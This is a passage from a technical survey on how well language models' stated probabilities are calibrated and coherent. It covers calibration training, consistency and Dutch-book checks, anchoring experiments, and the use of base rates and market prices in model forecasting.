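Discrimination improved less reliably. For the model trained on HotpotQA, RLCR raised the AUROC on new tasks from 0.54 to 0.68. In Lee and Lee's three models, it rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. So much of the improvement in calibration on new tasks probably came from lower confidence overall.

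Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR reduced accuracy on mathematics by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On new tasks, two of the three models were more accurate with RLCR than with training for correctness alone.

The gains from the other training methods also transfer only partly. After *ConfTuner* training on HotpotQA, the average ECE on four unseen datasets fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral. Llama's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while Qwen's on GSM8K stayed at 0.13. In the CalibSFT tests, RLCR's ECE on new kinds of question fell from 0.31 to 0.18. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also improved calibration on those questions, but its AUROC was 0.61, below the original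 model's 0.66.

All of these training experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters and questions whose answers can be checked immediately. They did not test whether the gains carry over to forecasts or to predictions of success on long tasks.

Lee and Lee try to improve transfer by also asking the model how confident it is that its reasoning is sound. Their reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty, which applies to any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and to high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The ECE on new kinds of question fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 for the three models, and accuracy was slightly higher than under RLCR.

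However, the added penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both have a weight of 1, the best confidence to report for an answer with probability p is:

c = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

For p = 0.5, this is 0.4. The reward therefore favours understating confidence. This may explain part of the improvement, since models tend to be overconfident on new kinds of question. The same incentive could make a model's probabilities worse on questions where it was already well calibrated or underconfident.

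## Consistency checks on a model's probabilities

In a consistency check, researchers ask a model for the probabilities of several logically related claims and test whether its answers are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability theory. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning it, the probabilities add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong whatever the result. Researchers do not need to know the outcomes to run this test, so they can use it on forecasts for distant years such as 2040 and on questions that nobody will ever settle.

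### The rules used as tests

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the first ten conditions in this table, where p(A) is the probability a model gives to A.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B |
| Conjunction | max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) |
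| Disjunction | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) |
| Conjunction with disjunction | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) |
| Separate parts | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) |
| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) |
| Chain of conditions | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) |
| Total probability | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) |
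| Martingale | expected future p(A) = present p(A) |

If a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to wind, for example, it must give rain and wind together between 0.3 and 0.6.

The martingale condition requires a forecaster's current credence to equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it gives a candidate a 0.6 chance of winning and thinks a debate will move this to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. The average is still 0.6, so the condition holds. If the average were 0.7, the forecaster should already give the candidate a 0.7 chance.

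### The sure-loss argument

The classic argument for obeying these rules uses bets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and treats these numbers as fair prices, would pay $1.10 for both tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the forecaster gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If its probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, it would sell both tickets for 90 cents and have to pay out $1.

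A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the forecaster. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent. The argument assumes that the forecaster will take either side of any bet at its own prices and values every dollar equally. Writing "60%" does not commit a model to any bets, so in these experiments the loss only measures incoherence. Circular preferences can be exploited in a similar way.

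Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the argument into a number. They compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with total stakes of at most $1:

profit = max over bets b, min over outcomes j, of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the bettor sells the forecaster half of each ticket, receives 55 cents and pays out 50, for a profit of 0.05. The profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, because lowering both 0.6 and 0.5 by 0.05 removes the incoherence and no smaller change to both numbers would.

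### How Paleka and colleagues built their test

Paleka and colleagues took 242 yes-or-no questions that resolved between May and August 2024 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. They had a language model write others from news articles, changing names and other details so that the answer would not always be yes. They used 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy. They also generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them for long-term use.

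GPT-4o turned the questions into logically related groups. For checks that combine different questions, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant combinations for each check. This avoided odd pairings, such as asking about the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. A model also filtered out groups with the wrong logic, such as a "negation" that did not reverse the original question. The forecasting models then answered each question separately.

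A bettor could make unlimited money from a forecaster whose prices never changed. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker, which adjusts its prices as people trade. Someone who moves the price of A from p to q earns ln(q / p) if A happens and ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't. This is the improvement in the logarithmic score. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across the group. For negation it is:

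violation = −2 ln[√(p(A) × (1 − p(not A))) + √((1 − p(A)) × p(not A))]

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Their violation is 0.010, and the trader's best prices are about 0.55 and 0.45. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair just fails. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057 because the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

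The researchers also measured how many standard deviations the model's answers were from those of a hypothetical forecaster. This forecaster would estimate each probability by running a simulation many times.

### Consistency and later accuracy

The test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Even OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from forecasting platforms and 52% of those from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often, and the consequence check less often, on 27% and 18% of the groups respectively.

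The next table shows how the arbitrage measure correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive value means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
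| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Separate parts | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conjunction with disjunction | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are only a little higher than those for a general exam, MMLU, where error rates correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The statistical measure correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small group of forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks.

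A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the checks for separate parts, conditional probability and the chain of conditions, which have the three highest correlations on news questions. Hedging towards 50% helps a poor forecaster pass the other seven checks but not these three, which helps explain why these three are more informative.

### What ArbitrageForecaster gains and costs

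The trader's best prices are coherent, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, asks a model for a probability for each, and returns the trader's price for the original. If the model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase, the program returns 0.555, the average of the two on the log-odds scale.

ArbitrageForecaster's results can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase. Applying it to its own output can narrow the gap, but each extra round of a two-question check doubles the number of forecasts. Four rounds require 16 forecasts for one answer, plus the calls that write the questions. Because the method needs so many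 calls, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o mini.

The program became more consistent on the checks it was using, and extra rounds helped further. It improved most on negation and least on total probability. However, neither its consistency on other checks nor the accuracy of its forecasts improved reliably.

The trader's prices are guaranteed to have a better total logarithmic score than the original probabilities across the whole group of questions, but the gain is often tiny. With 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not A, the total gain is 0.010. If A happens, changing its forecast from 0.6 to 0.55 gives a user who asked only about A a worse forecast, and the gain comes entirely from the forecast for not A.

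*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that training has a similar limit. A model trained on checks up to a certain size should become more coherent on new questions of the same form, but not on checks that link more claims. Training on every combination of claims is impractical because checking full coherence becomes computationally hard as the number of claims grows.

### Newer models

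Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 stock market cases from late 2025. Each model saw a stock's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. This gave 14 events per case, and the model estimated the probability of each one in a fresh context.

In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in the range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above, and 0.8167 to either range. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. If each ticket is priced at the model's probability and pays 1 when its event occurs, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the two combined makes a profit of 0.011 whatever the stock does.

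The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make the probabilities coherent, at least one of them would therefore typically have to change by about 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 points for the second. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures were similar (rank correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may cover the test dates, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

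On this scale, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its negation give a profit of 0.05, so GPT-OSS-120B was usually well within the tolerance that Paleka and colleagues allowed. Stock returns with 60 past values in the prompt are probably easier to judge consistently than elections, so this result is not clear evidence of progress since o1-mini.

Coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence nearly disappeared. Averaging up to five runs helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five. Adding a news headline or an irrelevant remark about having had coffee made the answers less coherent, as did some irrelevant numbers. The average profit was also higher, at 0.007 to 0.008, for daily returns two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody can compute a Brier score for those forecasts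 until the returns are known, but the consistency check already provides some information about them.

### Patterns in the violations

Incoherence could come from random noise, but Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a systematic pattern in 2024. They asked two GPT and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half on English weather and half on politics and society. The questions covered each event, both together, either one, and one without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should equal 0, such as:

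Z₁ = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B)

Z₃ = p(A) + p(B and not A) − p(A or B)

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like Z₁, were close to 0 on average. Sums with one extra plus term, like Z₃, were too high, and those with two extra plus terms were even higher. Human judgments show the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ, imagines N cases and combines the results with a prior belief centred on 0.5. If β is the strength of the prior, the average judgment is:

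E = (N / (N + 2β)) × θ + β / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for either become judgments of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. Z₃ is then 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10, although the underlying probabilities are coherent. In Z₁, the added amounts cancel. The theory also predicts that repeated judgments vary most near 0.5, which Zhu and Griffiths observed in the models. Larger models deviated less. A rival theory that adds random noise to the imagined cases fits the data about equally well, so the results do not establish which mechanism is responsible.

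*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested a wider range of claims. GPT-4o generated claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. For each of the 517 claims left after filtering, the researchers checked by hand a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They asked seven models for probabilities directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with a method that generates arguments for and against each claim. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they also averaged the five most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities.

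When GPT-4o was asked directly for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, the two added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 59% of pairs. The average across all seven models was 72%, and it barely changed with step-by-step reasoning (73%) or the argument method (71%). GPT-4o gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 66% of pairs, and a more general version a higher probability in 74%.

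The last two figures overstate the incoherence. Freedman and Toni count equal probabilities as failures because they assume that the modified claims always differ in probability. But the difference may be tiny, and models favour round numbers. A model that gives 70% to both claims is imprecise, but no bettor could exploit it.

### CoherenceBench

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) developed a set of tests called CoherenceBench in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. ICML lists what appears to be the same work under the title *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. The tests cover structural coherence (whether probabilities obey the rules of probability), faithfulness (whether rewording leaves them unchanged) and usefulness (calibration and discrimination). The main experiment compared stated probabilities, P(True) and sampled frequencies from 16 runs of a Qwen reasoning model with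 30 billion parameters.

On SimpleQA, the sum of the stated probabilities for different answers to the same question differed from 1 by an average of 5.1. This can happen if a model gives six different answers in repeated runs and rates each at nearly 100%. Sampled frequencies always add up to 1, so they pass this check automatically.

The other structural tests use questions with two steps, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" The probability of getting the full answer right should equal the probability of identifying the director multiplied by the probability of then naming the right country. Stated probabilities differed from this product by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for sampled frequencies. But the smaller error is misleading, because a model that rates everything at 100% also passes (1 × 1 = 1). Sampled frequencies were far better at distinguishing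 right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.56.

Matta and colleagues' main finding is that in 31% of cases, the most common answer was sampled more often for the full question than for its second step alone. They call this a violation because the second step should be easier once the model knows the director's name. But a coherent forecaster could show the same pattern. Suppose the model wrongly believes that the director is a famous Italian, so it confidently answers "Italy" to the full question. The second step then names the real director, whom the model knows little about, so its answers vary. The 31% therefore includes factual mistakes as well as incoherence, and perhaps also cases in which sampled frequencies do not match credences.

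The paper also reports that common ways of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged. Yet telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced the average violation of the product rule from 0.24 to 0.14, while barely changing how much the sampled frequencies differed between paraphrases.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues also train a model by penalising the sure loss on four kinds of check. This improved structural coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on data unlike the training examples. The result is more encouraging for coherence than ArbitrageForecaster's, but better coherence does not guarantee better forecasts.

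### Drift when a model repeats its answer

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale condition on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They told each model to answer the same multiple-choice question again and again within one conversation, so that it could see its earlier answers. If θₙ is the model's set of probabilities for the next answer after n answers, the condition is:

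E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

The model receives no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not move in a predictable direction. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers, which the model had given independently when asked the plain question. They also fine-tuned the models to make their early probabilities match the later ones. The table shows the results for Llama on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

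| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78% | 0.11 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.13 |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 78% | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning with five seeds | 77% | 0.07 |

Repetition without seeds lowered accuracy by 28 points, so the probabilities the model settled on did not improve on its original belief. The instructions include an example list with varied answers, which may have led the model to vary its own. Seeds restored the accuracy and reduced drift, but calibration was worse than with an ordinary question. On a short version of MMLU, however, seeds reduced the ECE from 0.25 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but does not guarantee good calibration.

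### What passing or failing a check shows

A coherent forecaster can be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar's example is a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against these forecasts, because they could all come true together.

Calibrated probabilities can also be incoherent. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to 200 events and their negations:

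| Number of events | p(A) | p(not A) | Times A happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 100 claims, 0.4 to another 100, and 0.5 to the negation of each claim. If 60 claims in the first group and 40 in the second come true, then 40 + 60 = 100 of the 200 negations also come true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every pair of probabilities is incoherent because the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

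Averaging a model's conflicting probabilities can hide the conflict without adding any knowledge. If a model gives 0.9 to a false claim and 0.3 to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster's method changes them to about 0.82 and 0.18. The new probabilities are coherent, but the false claim still gets 0.82. Asking about all the events in one prompt raises the same concern, because the model may only be making the numbers add up.

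Defenders of consistency checks can reply that incoherence at least shows where not to trust a number. Zhu and Griffiths cite a supporting proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. A consistent bias can also reveal miscalibration before any outcome is known. If a model gives events 0.6 on average and their negations 0.5, its overall average is 0.55, but exactly half of these claims must be true, so its probabilities are 5 percentage points too high on average. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) extends this idea to general lower bounds on calibration error.

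The reply is weaker for individual forecasts. A failed check does not show which probability is wrong. The correlations with accuracy compare whole models, so they don't show that a model's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its other forecasts. Some failures may also come from badly written questions, such as a supposed negation that leaves out a possible outcome. And incoherence is not always a fault. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the coherence rules apply to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not generally to pretrained models, whose token probabilities only have to match text.

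A user can still treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, its answers imply two estimates for the event, 0.6 and 0.5. If a decision requires a probability above 0.3, both estimates support it and the inconsistency hardly matters. If it requires 0.55, the decision depends on which question the user asked, and the user needs better evidence. The user learns less from close agreement between the two estimates, since the same mistaken belief can produce both.

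## How a number in the prompt moves a model's estimate

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards it. In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

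Forecasters also use anchors deliberately. They start from a base rate (how often events of this kind have happened) or a market price, then adjust for what they know about the case. This method differs from the bias in how far the number should move someone who knows where it came from. A price set by many well-informed traders should move them a long way, but they should ignore a number from a wheel.

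A model often isn't told where the number in its prompt came from. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ask a model to play a manager and choose what share of a budget to allocate, from 0% to 100%. A second version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Software generated the 87, so it carries no information about the right share, but the model doesn't know this and could reasonably take it as a hint about what is usual. A prompt that says the number came from a random wheel spin gives a cleaner test of bias.

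### The anchoring index

The anchoring index divides the difference between two estimates by the difference between the anchors that preceded them:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If anchors of 20% and 80% produce estimates of 35% and 53%, the index is (53 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's participants, the index was 20 / 55, or 0.36.

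One anchor can move the estimate more than the other without the index showing it. If the model in the first example gives 50% with no anchor, the low anchor moved its estimate by 15 points and the high one by only 3. Detecting this requires a control prompt without an anchor.

Nor does a high index prove bias. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds given by the base rate by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't:

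new odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 23% and a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds are (0.23 / 0.77) × 2 = 0.60, or a probability of 37%. With a base rate of 50%, the same evidence gives 67%. The base rates differ by 27 points and the estimates by 29, so a perfect reasoner has an index of 29 / 27, or about 1.1.

### Experiments with hints and random numbers

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a prediction game, 30 times each. Every prompt contained a first hint, and the anchored prompts added a second one, either low or high. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on a Sunday. The first hint gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the second was a prediction by "Tom" (60°F) or "Sally" (76°F). For other questions, the second hint was a fact. A question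 about Tesla's future share price, for example, gave the stock's low or high on an earlier day.

GPT-4 had an average index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions. Hints had a much larger effect on GPT-4 when they were presented as someone's prediction. The difference between its mean answers, divided by the gap between the hints, averaged about 0.25 for the 42 ordinary factual questions and 0.88 for the 12 with someone's prediction.

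Lou and Sun call all of this anchoring bias, but last week's share price is relevant to next week's, and even a stranger's forecast may contain some information. An index of 0.88 still looks too high when the prompt identifies the forecaster only by a first name and a connection with the game.

Later experiments used numbers that are plainly irrelevant. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on variations of the question about the United Nations. He computed the probability that each model gave to every answer from "0%" to "100%", rather than sampling answers, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and used them to calculate a weighted average answer. This method can detect a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points,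 an index of 0.13. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but Llama 2's estimate sometimes moved away from it.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence with a low or high number from a slot machine (the anchor) before each of 100 factual questions. Each question had nine possible answers, including the correct one and both anchors. The control prompts replaced the number with a string of Xs. They report each shift in the model's estimate as a fraction of the range of answers, so the shifts after low and high anchors roughly add up to an index.

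| Experiment | Numbers shown | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, people | Wheel | 0.36 |
| Lou and Sun, GPT-4 | Relevant facts | 0.25 |
| Lou and Sun, GPT-4 | Someone's prediction | 0.88 |
| Valencia-Clavijo, six small models | Wheel or similar | 0.13 |
| Owusu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Slot machine | 0.34 |
| Owusu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Slot machine | 0.09 |

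The questions and answer formats differ too much to rank the models or compare them with people. Format alone can change the result. When questions had nine options, low anchors lowered Qwen2.5-7B Instruct's average answer and high anchors raised it on 66% of them. With two options, this happened on only 2% of questions. All of these models are also old or small, so the table is weak evidence of how strongly an irrelevant number would move a current frontier model.

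### How the anchor reaches the answer

Owusu and colleagues also looked for the connections inside each model that carry the effect. They ran the control prompt but replaced most of the model's internal activity with activity from the anchored prompt, leaving only a chosen set of connections at their control values. If the model then favours the correct answer over the anchor as much as in the control, the chosen connections carry most of the anchor's influence. Connections between components explained the effect better than individual components did.

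Low and high anchors mostly acted through the same connections. When the researchers kept the most important 5% for each, about two thirds were shared, and a set chosen using low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Post-training changed which connections mattered. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its own top 5% recovered 92% of the difference between the control and anchored prompts, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A repair to a model's internals might therefore work for anchors in both directions but fail after further training. Owusu and colleagues did not test a repair, and their results cover only multiple-choice answers.

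They also cite an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, in which anchors easily moved models with low confidence, even accurate ones, while models that were confidently wrong resisted. Resistance to an anchor is therefore not evidence that an answer is right. The finding also suggests that anchors matter more for forecasts, where the model is often unsure, than for well-known facts.

### Attempts to remove the pull

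For the 12 questions that included someone's prediction, Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to reflect on their answers, or to ignore the prediction. None of these four simple remedies worked reliably. When the models were told to ignore the prediction, the average index stayed almost unchanged at 0.89 for GPT-4 and rose from 0.78 to 0.88 for GPT-4o. This is stronger evidence of bias than the original result, because the instruction removed any doubt about whether the user wanted the model to use the number. The instruction may have made the bias worse by describing the prediction as an expert's.

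When the two predictions lay on opposite sides of GPT-4's original estimate, as on eight of the 12 questions, showing both returned its answer almost exactly to that estimate. When both lay on the same side, their effects did not cancel. On one such question, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction, 9.0 or 11.7 on average after seeing one of them, and 10 after seeing both. This remedy therefore depends on knowing roughly what the model would estimate without a prediction, and that estimate may itself be wrong.

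Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt is more dependable. A user who suspects that a number has influenced an answer can also ask again with a very different number. Any change in the estimate shows how much the number affects it, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

### Facts, hearsay and the form of the question

How far an estimate should move is also a question when the new information contains no number. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but learning that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby should make rain less likely. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested updates of this kind on 15 combinations of model and settings, using up to 240 everyday situations. Each situation came with a statement, a fact that made it more likely, and a fact that made it less likely. Half the prompts introduced the new fact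 with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that".

Jhang asked for the probability before and after the new fact in separate calls, so the first answer could not anchor the second. Let p₀ be the original probability, p₊ the probability after the supporting fact and p₋ the probability after the opposing one. The average movement in the expected direction is:

s = ½ [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ (p₊ − p₋)

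The original probability cancels out. When the prompts presented the facts as learned, s ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points across the 15 combinations, so the estimates moved in the right direction on average in every combination.

Hearsay moved the estimates less in 13 of the 15, by 2 to 9 points. This is reasonable, because someone may be mistaken or lying. But a careful discount for hearsay should shrink the effects of supporting and opposing facts without reversing them. The table shows the average change in probability, in percentage points, for four of the models:

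| Model | Opposing fact, learned / hearsay | Supporting fact, learned / hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −25.6 / −25.7 | +14.4 / +4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −17.3 / −17.2 | +17.8 / +16.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 / −16.5 | +25.9 / +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 / −13.9 | +25.4 / +24.0 |

OLMo discounted only the supporting facts, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted the opposing ones. Hearsay also made more estimates move in the wrong direction (up from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol). Jhang did not test whether the differences between supporting and opposing facts could be due to chance. The dataset contains no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether any model's estimates moved too much or too little.

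The form of the question also mattered. In some prompts, Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, which produced fewer extreme answers. The share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% fell from 42% to 5% for OLMo and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Having fewer extreme answers can make updates easier to see, because a model that starts at 100% can't go higher. But this method also reduced the average movement, from 20.0 points to 6.3 for OLMo and from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

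Qwen3-8B's answer moved 18.6 points when it gave a single estimate, 10.7 with the weighted average of several estimates, and 14.0 with only its most heavily weighted estimate. Averaging explains part of the drop because it pulls scattered estimates towards the middle. Researchers comparing how strongly two models react to an anchor or a fact should therefore ask both in the same format.

### Base rates and market prices as starting points

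*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can put an informative starting estimate in the prompt. For ForecastBench's market questions, the estimate is the market price or the crowd's forecast. For dataset questions, it is the base rate, meaning how often similar questions have resolved yes. For ACLED, a database of armed conflicts, the base rate is 0.23 for questions about any increase in events and 0.00 for questions about a tenfold rise. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at exactly 0, so a forecaster should treat a base rate of 0 as a small positive number.

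The market price is the most powerful single input for market questions. Using the price itself as the forecast, with no model, scores about 81.5 on the paper's index. A system that sees the price has to beat that score to show that its own reasoning helped, and beating a system without the price is not enough. Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench clearly beat the price.

A model can still be useful if it is less accurate than the market. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) finds that a model's disagreement with an outside forecast is valuable when it systematically corrects that forecast's errors. To see why, let m be the market price, f the model's forecast made without seeing the price, and y the outcome (1 or 0). A combined forecast moves from the price towards the model by a weight w:

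combined forecast = m + w(f − m)

The weight with the best expected Brier score is:

w = E[(f − m)(y − m)] / E[(f − m)²]

The numerator is positive if the model tends to be above the price when the price is too low and below it when the price is too high. Suppose the market gives 60% to each of 100 events, the model gives 90%, and 70 of them happen. The market's Brier score is 0.22 and the model's is worse, at 0.25. But the best weight on the model is (0.3 × 0.1) / 0.3² = 1/3, which gives a forecast of 70% and a Brier score of 0.21. In practice, the weight has to be estimated from earlier questions with known outcomes.

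If the model copies the price, f − m is 0 and no weight can improve the forecast. This is a good reason to ask for the model's own forecast before showing it the price, and to combine the two outside the model. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* also found that the model's corrections were smaller for markets and crowds with more participants. Larger groups may leave less for a model to add, but this is only a correlation.

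Researchers can test whether a model uses a number or merely copies it by changing the number and keeping everything else the same. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) did this by varying a hypothetical private estimate of how far a company's next earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol received the estimate along with the same anonymous financial data for 50 cases. When the data included past stock returns, GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts moved about 6% less than GPT-5.2's. Both models responded more strongly to the estimate with the returns than without them. A model that always copied the estimate would respond equally in both cases, so the returns affected how much weight the models gave the estimate. The experiment did not measure whether the estimate made the forecasts more accurate.

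The same paper tested how much current market information improved two statistical predictors of company earnings, one limited and one richer. Across 58,807 observations, adding the information reduced mean squared error by 0.60% for the limited predictor and 0.14% for the richer one. A stronger forecaster can already infer more from public records, so it gains less from the extra numbers. The same may be true of language models given a market price, but the experiment with GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol does not establish this.

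These results support giving a model a relevant base rate or price when the goal is the best forecast, since even copying a good price is better than ignoring it. They are much weaker evidence that the model will improve on the number. A base rate can mislead if the reference class is wrong. For a company that has just lost its main customer, the failure rate of all companies is a poor starting point, and a model that stays close to it will be too optimistic.

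### A model's own earlier answers

In a long conversation, the model's previous estimates are part of the prompt and can act as anchors. Valencia-Clavijo cites work by Stureborg and colleagues in which models rated several qualities of a text, and their earlier ratings influenced later ones. A repeated answer could also make a model more confident without new evidence.

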